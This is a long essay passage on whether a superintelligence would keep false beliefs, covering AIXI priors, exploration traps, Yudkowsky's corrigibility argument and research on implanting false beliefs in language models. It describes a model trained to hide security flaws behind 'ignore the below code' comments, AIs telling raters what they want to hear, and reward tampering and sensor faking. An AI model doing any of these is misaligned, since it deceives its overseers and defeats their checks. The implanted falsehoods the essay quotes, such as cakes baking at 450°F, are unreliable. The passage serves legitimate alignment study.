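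An examiner can also leave AIXI unchanged and weight the test environments so that it scores badly. Suppose AIXI's first action is to turn left. The examiner gives 99% of the weight to an environment where turning left first leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while an agent that starts by turning right can score at least 0.99. With other weights, the examiner could give a near-perfect score to a policy of doing nothing. Both priors still give every environment some weight, so a rule against zero weights doesn't exclude them.

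Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective and that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence. Genewein and colleagues' 2026 guarantee is also relative, because they claim only that no other agent can expect more reward under the same prior.

Simplicity alone does not settle which prior is right, because it is measured by the length of a program, and that depends on the programming language. In the formal theory, it depends on the choice of a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. A language could have a one-word command for a very complicated world and need several pages to describe a simple one.

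The choice of machine matters much less for prediction alone. Changing it adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, however long the sequence is. A predictor sees the next item whatever it guessed, so it can correct false initial beliefs. An agent that acts sees only the results of what it did, so false initial beliefs can keep it from ever taking the actions that would correct them. Leike and Hutter show that no similar guarantee is possible for AIXI.

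So the formal theory alone is not enough to classify the dogmatic agent as irrational, because calling its prior bad requires a reason to prefer another. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence avoids this problem because it compares a mind with humans in the domains that interest us. Under that definition, the agent that refuses to open a valve can count as superintelligent even though its belief that the valve is dangerous is false.

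### Are such priors too contrived to matter?

No designer would choose to make an AI 99% certain that opening a valve leads to eternal punishment. Leike and Hutter accept that their priors are artificial and say that people should regard the universal machines behind them as "unnatural".

Turning this into a rule that excludes dogmatic machines is hard. One proposal is to accept a machine only if a short program can translate between it and some standard machine. But the dogmatic machine can pass this test if π is simple. With ε at 0.01, it needs only seven more bits to imitate the standard machine. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of π, which is short if π is simple. The proposal also doesn't specify which machine should be the standard. Markus Müller tried to find the most natural machines by asking how easily each one simulates the others, but found that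 the averages he was looking for do not exist.

The lack of a rule doesn't make dogmatic priors likely. The theorem shows that good reasoning can coexist with a permanent false belief, but not how often it will. A trained system doesn't start from a prior that somebody wrote down, and training pushes it to correct many of its errors.

But the problem doesn't require an extreme prior. Suppose an agent earns 0.6 by a method it knows well. It has never tried a second method, which would earn 0.65. It assigns a 10% probability to the false idea that the second method leads to permanent ruin, which would earn 0, and expects 0.65 otherwise. It therefore values the second method at 0.9 × 0.65, or 0.585, and keeps using the first. What it sees while using the first method may give it no reason to change that 10%. A sensible agent could have a doubt like this, and the doubt would last as long as the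 99% certainty about the valve.

Untested errors of this kind are hard to avoid entirely. Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI does not eventually learn to act as well as possible in every computable environment, and Leike shows that this holds for any prior that gives every environment some weight. An agent that maximises expected reward explores only when it expects to gain more reward from what it learns than it gives up by exploring, so it stops exploring once it is certain enough.

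Experiments with small programs show how much an agent's prior affects its exploration. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, tested approximations of AIXI in a maze of 100 squares with a single dispenser that gave rewards. An agent that assumed there was only one dispenser stopped searching once it had found that one. Another agent treated whether each square held a dispenser as a separate question, so it kept searching and earned less. The first agent was right to stop, but only because its assumption happened to be true.

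A different prior makes an agent fatalistic instead of dogmatic. Leike and Hutter's "indifference prior" applies to an agent that cares about a fixed number of steps. If the agent can only answer yes or no, it in effect believes that a separate coin toss at each step decides whether its answer takes effect or is reversed. It therefore expects the same reward whatever it does, however often its answers have taken effect before. Its choices depend on how it breaks ties, so it could waver like Agent D, which closed the valves on one run and left them open on the next, without breaking any rule of probability. This prior is even more artificial than the dogmatic one, since someone has to tailor it to the agent's lifespan, and it can stop working if the agent lives longer.

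### Exploration and its price

A more practical solution is to make the agent explore even when it doesn't expect to benefit. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a possible world at random, favoring the worlds it considers more likely, and acts for a while as if that world were real. It then updates its beliefs and picks again.

With Thompson sampling, an agent that is 99% sure of punishment would still pick a world without punishment about once in every hundred draws. It would then act for a period as if that world were real, which might well include opening the valve. If it received a reward, it would know that the punishing world wasn't real. Leike proves that the expected performance of an agent using this method eventually approaches the best possible from any prior that gives the true world some weight. Another method, BayesExp, adds periods in which the agent ignores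 reward and looks for the most informative experiments.

Both methods can have serious drawbacks. In Aslanides's maze, the agent using Thompson sampling needed many more steps to get started than the approximation of AIXI, and in 50 runs it never found the dispenser within the first 50 steps. It still did better than a common learning method that explores at random.

The bigger problem is that some mistakes are permanent. Leike describes two possible worlds. In one, a first action leads to zero reward for ever and a second leads to full reward for ever. In the other, the results are reversed. An agent can't find out which world it is in without risking zero reward for ever. To be asymptotically optimal, meaning sure of eventually acting as well as possible in every environment, an agent has to investigate every trap, because a trap might contain something valuable. Leike credits the philosopher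 Toby Ord with this summary: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal." BayesExp has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

A sane AI that runs a water supply should refuse to add an untested chemical to the water just to find out whether it kills people. An AI that falsely believes a valve is dangerous refuses to open it for a reason that seems just as good to it. A rule that forced both to experiment would correct the false belief about the valve, but it might also lead the sane AI to poison the city.

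A compromise would be to explore only where mistakes are reversible. Leike shows that in environments where an agent can always recover, and with suitable weights on later rewards, Thompson sampling loses very little per step in the long run. But the agent has to judge in advance which mistakes it could recover from. The agent that fears the valve would judge opening it to be irreversible and not try it, so someone else would have to make that judgement.

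## Whether a superintelligence would correct its own false beliefs

The agent that fears the valve stays wrong because it never opens the valve. Most false beliefs aren't shielded from evidence like this. An engineer who is wrong about how much pressure a pipe can take will eventually see one burst. If a mind became superintelligent by learning from its mistakes, we might expect it to have lost most of its false beliefs. Goals don't seem to get corrected this way, since wanting a city empty doesn't lead an agent to make wrong predictions. If beliefs and goals differ in this way, a superintelligence with mad goals is much more likely than one with mad beliefs.

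### Why reality might correct only beliefs

Yudkowsky gives a well-known version of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. The argument concerns minds shaped by an outside process, such as natural selection or gradient descent. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, measures the network's error on some examples, then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce that error.

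Yudkowsky argues that an optimization process such as gradient descent pushes every mind towards the same picture of the world, because questions about the environment have one right answer, or a small group of them. He writes that when a mind makes wrong predictions because of a false belief, "reality hits back". A mind that handles evidence badly also predicts badly, and gradient descent fixes the fault in a way that fits with everything else the mind has learned.

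Goals have no single right answer of this kind. An agent could have any of a vast number of goals and choose to keep the one it has, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to murder people. Training can compare goals only by how they make the agent act in the situations that come up during training. Suppose engineers train two AIs to run a water supply. One wants the residents to be safe, and the other wants the safety sensors to show good readings. While the sensors work, both AIs act identically and get the same score, so training doesn't favour either. A third AI wants the residents to be safe but believes that chlorine breeds bacteria, so it gets a bad score almost immediately.

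Yudkowsky also thinks good reasoning has a fairly simple core that keeps working in unfamiliar situations. Human brains evolved without any need for spaceflight, yet people reached the Moon. He sees no similarly simple core that would make good goals carry over. Natural selection favoured only reproductive success, but people invented contraception. He concludes that as AIs become more capable, their abilities will extend to new situations more reliably than their good behaviour will.

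This argument is persuasive about beliefs that training tests, but training leaves some beliefs untested. Two AIs could disagree about what would happen if every pump in the city failed at once, and still get the same score as long as the pumps keep running. Yudkowsky could answer that a mind with sound general principles would work this out from what it knows about pumps. Often it would, and this is an advantage beliefs have over goals, because an AI can't work out whether to want people safe from what it knows about pumps.

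Training also compares a mind's outputs with data or people's judgements, not directly with reality, and Yudkowsky himself points out elsewhere in the list for MIRI that people who rate an AI's answers make systematic errors. If every rater thinks a harmless mineral is poisonous, training rewards the AI for calling it poisonous. The AI might come to believe this, or it might learn both the truth and what raters like to hear, and it would get the same ratings either way.

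### An AI that says 222 + 222 = 555

Yudkowsky gives 222 + 222 = 555 as an example of a belief that would be hard to instil. He imagines engineers trying to train a system to make an exception for this one sum after it has learned the general rules of arithmetic by solving many problems. He thinks they might succeed on problems similar to the training examples, but that the exception would very probably fail on different ones.

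A false belief about arithmetic would lead to failures. Suppose an AI believes that 222 + 222 = 555 and needs 555 metres of pipe for a new main. It orders two lengths of 222 metres and ends up 111 metres short. An AI that learns from surprises would look for the cause and find the bad sum. To prevent this, engineers who wanted to preserve the belief would have to shield it from the AI's ordinary way of correcting itself. They would also have to protect that shielding from the AI's scrutiny, since an AI that examined its own reasoning might notice that it never revises this one belief and ask why.

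The belief that 222 + 222 = 555 also conflicts with the rest of arithmetic. The AI knows that 111 + 111 = 222, so 222 + 222 must be four times 111, which is 444. If the answer is also 555, then 444 = 555. Subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 gives 0 = 1. From there the AI could prove that any two numbers are equal. To avoid this, it has to give up the belief, give up the ordinary rules, or avoid ever using the two together.

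The AI could also satisfy its trainers more easily by learning that people want to hear "555" when they ask this particular question, while still using 444 whenever it orders pipe. It would pass every test that asked it for the sum, but the engineers would have changed only what it says. Like the hospital patient who claimed that the nurses were poisoning him but ate their food anyway, the AI would say one thing and act on another, though it needn't be confused.

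Yudkowsky used this example to argue that it would be hard to make a powerful AI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or switch it off, because an AI that is off can't achieve most goals. In his view, corrigibility is like the false sum, an exception that the rest of the AI's reasoning tends to undo. This complicates the contrast between beliefs and goals. Reality may not refute a goal, but an agent's other goals can still give it a reason to change that goal, just as other sums give it a reason to reject 555.

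### Could someone build a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5?

Yudkowsky has conceded that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could write a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5. The textbook, which he imagines in the preamble to the list for MIRI, contains all the simple ideas that turned out to work. So his claim about 555 is about what training is likely to produce, not what a skilled enough designer could do.

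It is hard to picture a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. It could never rely on that belief in a calculation that mattered, because it would get the wrong answer. To find out how many bolts two pairs make, it would have to count them or work out 3 + 1 instead. If it examined its own thinking, it would have to overlook these workarounds or justify them with a false explanation, which would need other false beliefs to support it. If other minds pointed out the mistake, it would have to answer their arguments or avoid the subject, while still reasoning brilliantly about everything else.

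If the detours worked perfectly, it would be doubtful whether the superintelligence still believed that 2 + 2 = 5. It would say that the answer is 5, and might represent the sum as true internally, but it would build bridges as if the answer were 4. The belief could survive only if it had almost no effect on the superintelligence's actions. A false belief that guided those actions would be more dangerous, but failures would also be much more likely to reveal it.

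The concession is still unsettling because it suggests that a mind's sanity could depend on how someone first set it up, however well it reasons afterwards. The dogmatic prior is a formal example.

### How a false belief can last

A false belief can survive experience for any of three reasons. The belief may make no difference to what the mind expects to observe, so no evidence bears on it. The mind may lose nothing by being wrong, and so have no reason to spend effort on the question. Or the process that revises the mind's beliefs may be unable to change this one.

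Evidence can also be too weak to correct a false belief in a useful amount of time. Suppose a mind starts with odds of a million to one against a true claim, and each relevant observation is only 1% more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Each observation multiplies the odds by 1.01, so the mind needs about 1,400 of them to reach even odds. If it gets one such observation a year, it will favor the false belief for about 1,400 years.

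A superintelligence could correct its false beliefs faster by finding better evidence. Yudkowsky notes that each bit of information a mind couldn't already predict can rule out at most half of the possibilities, weighted by their probability. If the possibilities are equally likely, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers are enough to pick one out of a million, though people usually need far more evidence.

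False beliefs that make no practical difference are mostly harmless. A superintelligence might be wrong about the colour of a long-dead king's horse, and it would be odd to call it insane for never checking. However, a belief that made no difference during training could matter a great deal later. The AI would then get feedback, but its first mistake might already have done irreversible harm, such as poisoning the people who drink from a reservoir.

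A shield keeps a mind from using the evidence that exists against a false belief, which makes it the condition closest to delusion in people. It could be a prior probability of zero, a habit of avoiding the relevant test, or a reward for repeating the false claim. Greater intelligence might help a mind discover a shield by studying its own reasoning. But it could also help the mind invent better excuses for the belief, so we can't assume that shields disappear as minds become more intelligent.

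### Questions without feedback

Observation gives almost no feedback on some important questions. If there are moral truths, a superintelligence could be wrong about them without making a single bad prediction, so no experiment would reveal its mistake. For example, if it falsely believed that the suffering of fish doesn't matter, it could still predict how a fish's brain and behavior would respond to a hook and what biologists would write about it.

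Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, looks more promising because we can see how well different choices turn out, but Newcomb's problem complicates this. A predictor that is right 99% of the time lets a player take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. It has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Players who take only the closed box win $990,000 on average, and players who take both win $11,000.

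Some philosophers think this proves that taking one box is rational. Others reply that the predictor has already filled the boxes, so taking both always gets the player $1,000 more than taking only the closed one, and that the predictor rewards irrational people. Both sides agree on how much players who make each choice will win, but they disagree about what those results show, so a superintelligence could watch a million rounds without learning anything that settles the dispute.

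A superintelligence might also wonder whether it is in a simulation. A perfect simulation would look exactly like the real world, so no observation could change the odds between the two. The superintelligence's conclusion would depend on its initial probabilities and on arguments about how many simulations there are likely to be. An imperfect simulation might contain clues that it isn't real, and an AI that suspects its developers are testing it can look for them. But finding no clues would never prove that it was dealing with real people.

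Minds can make some progress on such questions by checking whether their views are consistent. Someone who says that all suffering matters and that fish suffer, but that the suffering of fish doesn't matter, has to give up at least one of these claims. This is like the conflict between 555 and the rest of arithmetic, but it narrows down the answer much less. A sum has only one acceptable answer, whereas this person could become consistent by deciding that the suffering of fish matters or that only some suffering does.

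In philosophy, human feedback is a poor substitute for feedback from the world. Developers can eventually test a bridge design by seeing whether the bridge stands. But if they reward an AI for philosophical arguments that people find convincing, it may get better at convincing people without getting better at philosophy. A superintelligence could therefore be far better than us at engineering but no more reliable than we are about ethics, and perhaps neither it nor we could tell.

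False beliefs about these questions wouldn't usually count as delusions, because there is no strong evidence against them. But they could lead to behaviour that looks insane. An AI convinced that it was in a simulation, and that simulated people feel nothing, might shut off a city's water out of mild curiosity. It could care about real people and otherwise handle evidence well. It would be dangerous because it held a firm view on a question where the evidence supports only an uncertain one.

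### Implanting false beliefs in language models

Researchers have tried to give language models false beliefs on purpose, hoping, for example, to catch a misaligned model by making it think that nobody is watching. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested a method called synthetic document fine-tuning, which further trains an existing model on documents written by another AI (Wang, Griffin et al., 2025, *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*). They began with a detailed description of a world in which some falsehood was true. An AI then wrote news articles, textbook passages and other documents that might exist in that world. In most of the experiments, the researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 40,000 of these documents.

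They counted a model as believing a claim if it consistently acted as though the claim were true. This is a practical definition, but *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* warns that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that are easy to check. A model may act on a falsehood in one situation and reject it in another.

After training on documents about a false law of gravity, in which the force weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, Haiku used the false law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers described both laws and asked which was true, it picked the right one. Another falsehood used in training, close to Yudkowsky's example, was that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where in the world someone calculates them. Wang and colleagues classed both among the most blatant falsehoods,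 and found that the models didn't fully accept falsehoods in that group.

A model can also act on a claim that it recognises as false. The researchers instructed a model to hide security flaws in the code it wrote, and trained it on documents claiming that human reviewers always skip code under a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments to its flawed code, even though it usually identified the claim as false when shown it alongside the true version. However, putting the claim in the model's instructions instead had a similar effect, so the training may have added little.

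### Challenge and longer reasoning

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deeply a model holds such beliefs. They implanted 24 falsehoods, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They compared document training with two other methods, writing the falsehood into the model's instructions and editing the model's internal numbers directly. Direct editing worked badly. With written instructions, the model used the falsehood but often gave it up when challenged.

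Document training had more lasting effects. One falsehood was that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The trained model used the higher temperature when it wrote recipes and code for a smart oven. The researchers also had models estimate what a bakery should spend to maintain its equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens get.

Slocum and colleagues then told the models that they had just been trained on something false and instructed them to answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced the share of answers that were consistent with the falsehoods. In another test, a second AI argued against the falsehood over four turns, pointing out contradictions. The trained models mostly held their position, and often tried to persuade the other AI by citing details from the invented world.

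Thinking for longer didn't help either. The researchers repeated the document training on six of the falsehoods with Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers. They told it to think critically about possible contradictions, and in one version to think out loud for between five seconds and a full working day. The amount of reasoning made almost no difference up to about 1,200 tokens (words or parts of words), after which the model began repeating itself. In one case its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but it still answered 450°F. Models rarely changed a view they had reached early in their reasoning.

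The main thing that mattered was how badly a falsehood conflicted with what the model already knew. The researchers used four groups:

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Did the belief survive challenge? | Could a probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
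| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

The probes in the last column are simple statistical tests that look for a pattern in the model's internal activity separating false statements from true ones. Slocum and colleagues ran them on a smaller Llama model with 20 implanted falsehoods and 20 implanted truths. A successful probe doesn't prove that the model internally represented the falsehoods as false. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers suspect that the probes were partly detecting this difference.

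These results fit the conditions for lasting error quite well. A falsehood about a recent event survives because it conflicts with almost nothing the model knows, whereas a false law of gravity conflicts with a great deal. But the models gained surprisingly little from arguments and extra thinking. The researchers suggest that current training for reasoning doesn't encourage models to question what they firmly believe. If so, a model could become much better at solving problems without getting much better at finding its own mistakes.

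The experiments are a weak test of whether experience would correct a false belief. The models read arguments about cakes but never baked one. Their internal numbers stayed fixed after training, so they couldn't learn permanently from anything in a conversation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't thoroughly test what happens when a model keeps encountering contrary information over long use. A superintelligence that ran real ovens and kept learning would be much better placed to find out that 450°F burns cakes.

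### Does one false belief spread?

In *What happens when you train models on false facts*, implanting a falsehood in a model with about 3 billion parameters changed related beliefs to match, but also changed unrelated beliefs that should have stayed the same. In a model with about 8 billion parameters, unrelated beliefs stayed the same more reliably, but related ones didn't always change. So the pressure to be consistent seems fairly weak in models of this size. This helps a false belief survive, because the model never works out everything that follows from it.

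A newer experiment found a different kind of damage. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models to judge whether things were real or fictional, using real things, famous fictions such as Hogwarts, and names they had invented, such as the Ondari River. Document training on a single falsehood made models much worse at telling the real from the invented. This resembles what Loosemore would expect, that a mind which accepts one absurdity becomes unreliable on other matters. But the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics hardly changed.

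Sutradhar and Roger mainly wanted to build one model that would believe any claim placed between special labels in its instructions. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many falsehoods, each with its claim between the labels, and tested it on new ones. On simple questions, the original model acted on the new falsehoods without citing its instructions 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 falsehoods and 86% after 10,000. When someone pushed back, the beliefs held up less well than those from ordinary document training. The most blatant falsehoods were again hard to implant.

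The model sometimes revealed the source of a claim by writing that "the provided facts" supported its answer, so the researchers added training that penalised it for mentioning where a claim came from. They warn that this could teach the model to stop mentioning the source without believing the claim any more firmly, which is the problem of the AI that says 555. To check, they used a method that translates a model's internal activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These appeared often when the original model processed a false claim, but rarely in the trained models. This is some evidence that the trained models didn't internally register the claims as false, though the method could miss doubts that take another form.

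Researchers disagree about whether more capable models would be harder to fool. Wang and colleagues found that three Claude models of increasing ability accepted blatant falsehoods to about the same degree, and Slocum and colleagues found that document training worked as well or better in larger models. Sutradhar and Roger, whose models were all fairly small, expect that more capable models might resist because they know more and can examine themselves better. All of these models were far less capable than the best AI of 2026, so the measured trend is a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do.

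### Do good values generalise too?

Yudkowsky also argues that goals won't carry over to new situations as well as beliefs and abilities do. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic when he wrote his reply, thinks this is too pessimistic. Natural selection couldn't have made people want reproductive success as such, because until recently nobody had the concept. But language models learn from a huge amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. A model can understand a concept without caring about it, but Carlsmith thinks learning it early makes the model more likely to end up with goals that involve it.

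He also points out that fairly basic training has so far produced good behaviour in AI models, and that this behaviour extends reasonably well, though imperfectly, to situations the training didn't cover. He complains that people who worry about AI often treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard without treating good behaviour as evidence that it is easier than they thought. That complaint is fair, provided the good behaviour would have been less likely if the model had bad goals. If a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, its behaviour is little evidence about its goals.

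Anthropic has published results that support Carlsmith's view. It trains its Claude models partly on synthetic documents that fit Claude's constitution, the company's written account of the values Claude should have. It also trains them on good answers to difficult questions and rewards them for good behaviour in a variety of simulated tasks. All three methods helped reduce how often the models misbehaved in tests that tempted them to, in situations unlike their training. The document training uses the technique that made other models believe in methane-absorbing concrete, so that technique can evidently affect values as well as beliefs.

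But trained-in values may weaken as situations become less familiar. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on politically liberal or conservative conversations. The training affected a model's answers less as the questions became less similar in meaning to those conversations, although it still influenced a separate task that measured gender bias. Political opinions aren't the same as final goals, so this is only rough evidence of how goals would generalize.

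Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AIs' motives are already strange and will remain so. His main point is that an AI doesn't need perfect values if it follows instructions safely and refuses opportunities to seize power. An image classifier can make mistakes that no person would make and still be reliable enough to use, and he hopes the same could be true of an AI with strange motives. Even so, he considers it extremely dangerous to depend on strange drives to stop an AI smarter than people from taking control.

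His reply weakens the comparison with evolution more than it weakens the contrast between beliefs and goals. Developers can use human writing and feedback to push an AI towards good goals, and this may work better than Yudkowsky expects. But that pressure lasts only as long as people keep checking the AI and can still change it. If the AI has a slightly wrong belief about steel, it will keep encountering evidence of the error even after people stop checking. If its goal is slightly wrong, it may see that the results differ from what its developers intended, but that difference won't be an error by the standard of its own goal.

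## Failures that involve both beliefs and goals

An AI that wants only good readings from a city's water sensors may behave well until it can interfere with them. It can then get what it wants by making them report clean water forever. It could do this while knowing exactly what was in the pipes, though an engineer who caught it might think it had lost touch with reality. This failure is hard to classify as either a strange goal or a false belief, because the AI's goal concerns its own evidence. It is also hard to classify an agent whose goal depends on something that doesn't exist, or one that is better off believing something false.

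### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked what agents modelled on AIXI would do if they could control their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The world sends back an observation, and the box runs the program on it and passes the result to the agent. At first, the program leaves observations unchanged. The box stands for any way a real machine might interfere with its inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

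The first of their four agents wants reward, which arrives as part of each observation and is never more than 1. It can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Suppose it averages 0.6 without the box and thinks the box exists with probability P. Trying to use the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring the box is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The box is therefore the better choice once P exceeds about 71%. An agent that averages 0.9 would need to be about 91% sure, but it can become that sure by exploring. For the same reason, any agent that averages less than 1 will eventually choose the box.

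The second agent wants to reach a goal once, as soon as possible, and judges success only by what it observes. Each step of delay halves the value of success. If reaching the goal honestly takes ten steps and the box can fake the right observations in three, the agent should use the box whenever it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 1 in 128.

The third agent wants to predict its observations correctly. The world keeps surprising it, so it programs the box to show a sequence it can easily predict.

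The fourth agent wants knowledge, and it learns most from observations that it could not predict. It can't learn much from the box, since it wrote the box's program. Ring and Orseau argue that it would not use the box consistently, because doing so would stop it from learning about the world outside. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds the condition that the box can't generate perfectly random observations. A box that could might surprise the agent endlessly without teaching it anything.

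Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" rather than theorems with proofs. The argument about the reward-seeking agent is the simplest and the hardest to dispute, provided that the agent's final goal is the reward signal. An AI trained with rewards might want something other than reward.

### Whether the box deludes the agent

The reward-seeking agent only has to fake one number, its reward. It can leave its cameras alone and see the taps run dry while its reward stays at 1. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the box to human drug use, but point out that the agent keeps its ability to reason and receive information. It correctly believes that it will receive a reward of 1 and that the city has no water. If an engineer told it that the reward was fake, it would learn nothing new and would keep acting the same way. By the definitions used for the four water-supply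 agents, it is misaligned like Agent A, not deluded like Agent B.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chess program that gets a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If it were intelligent enough, it would alter its sensors to report the maximum reward instead of playing. They compare this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers people the most pleasant delusions but makes them useless to the real world. An agent would enter the machine if it wanted reward, but not if it wanted to win games on a real board.

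Such an agent could still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau also considered a world that can rewrite the agent's program. The only threat to a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box is then a change that stops it from using the box. In a simplified case, they argue that the best reward-seeking agent would act exactly like an agent whose only goal was to survive. It would need accurate beliefs about anyone who might interfere with it.

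The agents that want to reach a goal or predict their observations have to replace what they see, which leaves them ignorant of the world. But they need not mistake the fake observations for real ones, because they remember the programs they sent to the box and can take them into account when they update their beliefs. Telling the goal-seeking agent that it hadn't reached its goal in the outside world would make no difference, because its goal only requires the right observations.

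An agent can also mislead itself without wanting to. In *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a model has to find a prize in one of two boxes after learning from an expert who knows where the prize is. The expert's choice of box reveals the prize's location. If the model then chooses for itself but treats its choice as the expert's, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it picked. It picks at random, so it is wrong half the time. This is a failure of belief, and correcting the belief would help the model achieve its goal of finding the prize.

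### Reward tampering and Hibbard's remedy

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways for an agent to tamper with its reward. It can change the program that calculates the reward, for example so that every chess position counts as a win. It can also change the information the program receives, as the delusion box does. In one hypothetical example, a self-driving car finds a bug that makes its GPS show it at its destination, so it stops driving. The paper does not count it as tampering when an agent leaves the reward process alone but finds an unintended way to score well.

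An agent that judges its plans by its current reward program has no reason to change that program. Gandhi refuses the murder pill for the same reason. Making every position count as a win doesn't win any games, so the current program gives that plan a low score. But this doesn't protect the agent from false information, because the current program would give a high score to a convincing fake picture of a won game.

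Bill Hibbard, who earlier disputed Yudkowsky's story about smiley faces, proposed a remedy for this second problem in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He suggested that an agent should first learn a model of the world from its actions and observations, and then calculate utility from the state of the world in that model. He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs. They are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs themselves, so he has a reason to avoid delusions that would stop him from knowing how they are.

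In one of Hibbard's examples, an agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value of a switch in the outside world, and 0 otherwise. The switch takes a random value every fourth step and stays the same in between. If the agent keeps watching the switch, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the delusion box all the time, it can only guess and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box alone. If it has a false belief about the switch, correcting the belief makes it act differently and score better.

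Hibbard acknowledges that he shows this through examples rather than proving it for a broad class of agents. His argument also relies on the agent needing new information. If the world were perfectly predictable and the agent had already learned how it worked, the agent would lose nothing by no longer observing it. The remedy works only if the agent's model is accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

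An agent's sensors are also part of the world, so a utility function that depends on the state of the world can still favor tampering with them. Everitt and Hutter describe one that gives the highest value to states in which the agent's reward sensor always reports 1. An agent with this goal would tamper with its sensor even if it followed Hibbard's design, which helps only if the goal is about the right part of the world.

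The reward program also has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that records 90% confidence in one possibility and 10% in another as the pair (0.9, 0.1). If a new model records the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), a program written for the old model will reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model so that it goes on pursuing its current goal. It would then have a reason to reject a more accurate model, even though it weighs evidence correctly. The incentive disappears if designers make the agent plan as if its future choices will all use the current model.

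Finally, the thing the agent is supposed to care about may not appear in its model. A designer might specify a utility function that equals 1 when John Smith is healthy, but the agent can't apply that function if it finds nobody who fits the description. Hibbard says the agent might then fail, or keep searching for a match.

### Goals about things that don't exist

Suppose the people who built a city's water system believed in a river spirit and told the AI that runs the system to please her. If the AI keeps believing in the spirit despite overwhelming evidence against her existence, it is deluded. Correcting its belief would cure the delusion, but it isn't obvious what the AI should do once it no longer believes in her.

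One answer is that its goal stays the same. *Which values are stable under ontology*, a post on LessWrong, compares losing faith in God with the disappointment of a boy who comes home expecting cake and learns that his mother was too busy to bake one. He still values cake, and he could bake one himself. Similarly, religious people who stop believing in God might still value such a being if it existed. By this reasoning, the AI would still want to please a river spirit. It might conclude that nothing it does matters, or keep making offerings on the one-in-a-billion chance that she exists. It might even build something that counts as a river spirit and devote the city's water to pleasing it, which would probably look madder than the original worship even though it followed from a true belief.

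The cake is an easy case because the boy knows what a cake would be. A goal is harder to preserve if the agent's new model of the world doesn't include the thing it cared about. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of what the world contains and what states the world can be in. He imagines an agent that learned classical physics and wants to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as a certain movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects. It can't make plans until it works out what its goal means in the new model.

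AIXI avoids this problem because its goal concerns its reward signal, and the set of signals it could receive doesn't change when it learns more physics. But such a goal gives an agent a reason to use the delusion box. Giving the agent a goal about the outside world, as Hibbard proposes, reduces that incentive but exposes the agent to ontological crises.

### De Blanc's way of translating a goal

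De Blanc's method translates the states of the new model into states of the old one. It gives the probability that each new state corresponds to each old state. The agent then values a new state at the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities.

The method judges a translation by how closely the two models' predictions match. It translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts what an action would do there, and translates the result back. The result should match the new model's direct prediction. The method runs the same check in the other direction, and also compares the models' predictions of what the agent will observe. A program then makes small changes to the translation to reduce the mismatches.

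de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best of ten runs gave the translation in the table. The last column applies it to a goal that de Blanc didn't test, standing in the third place from the left.

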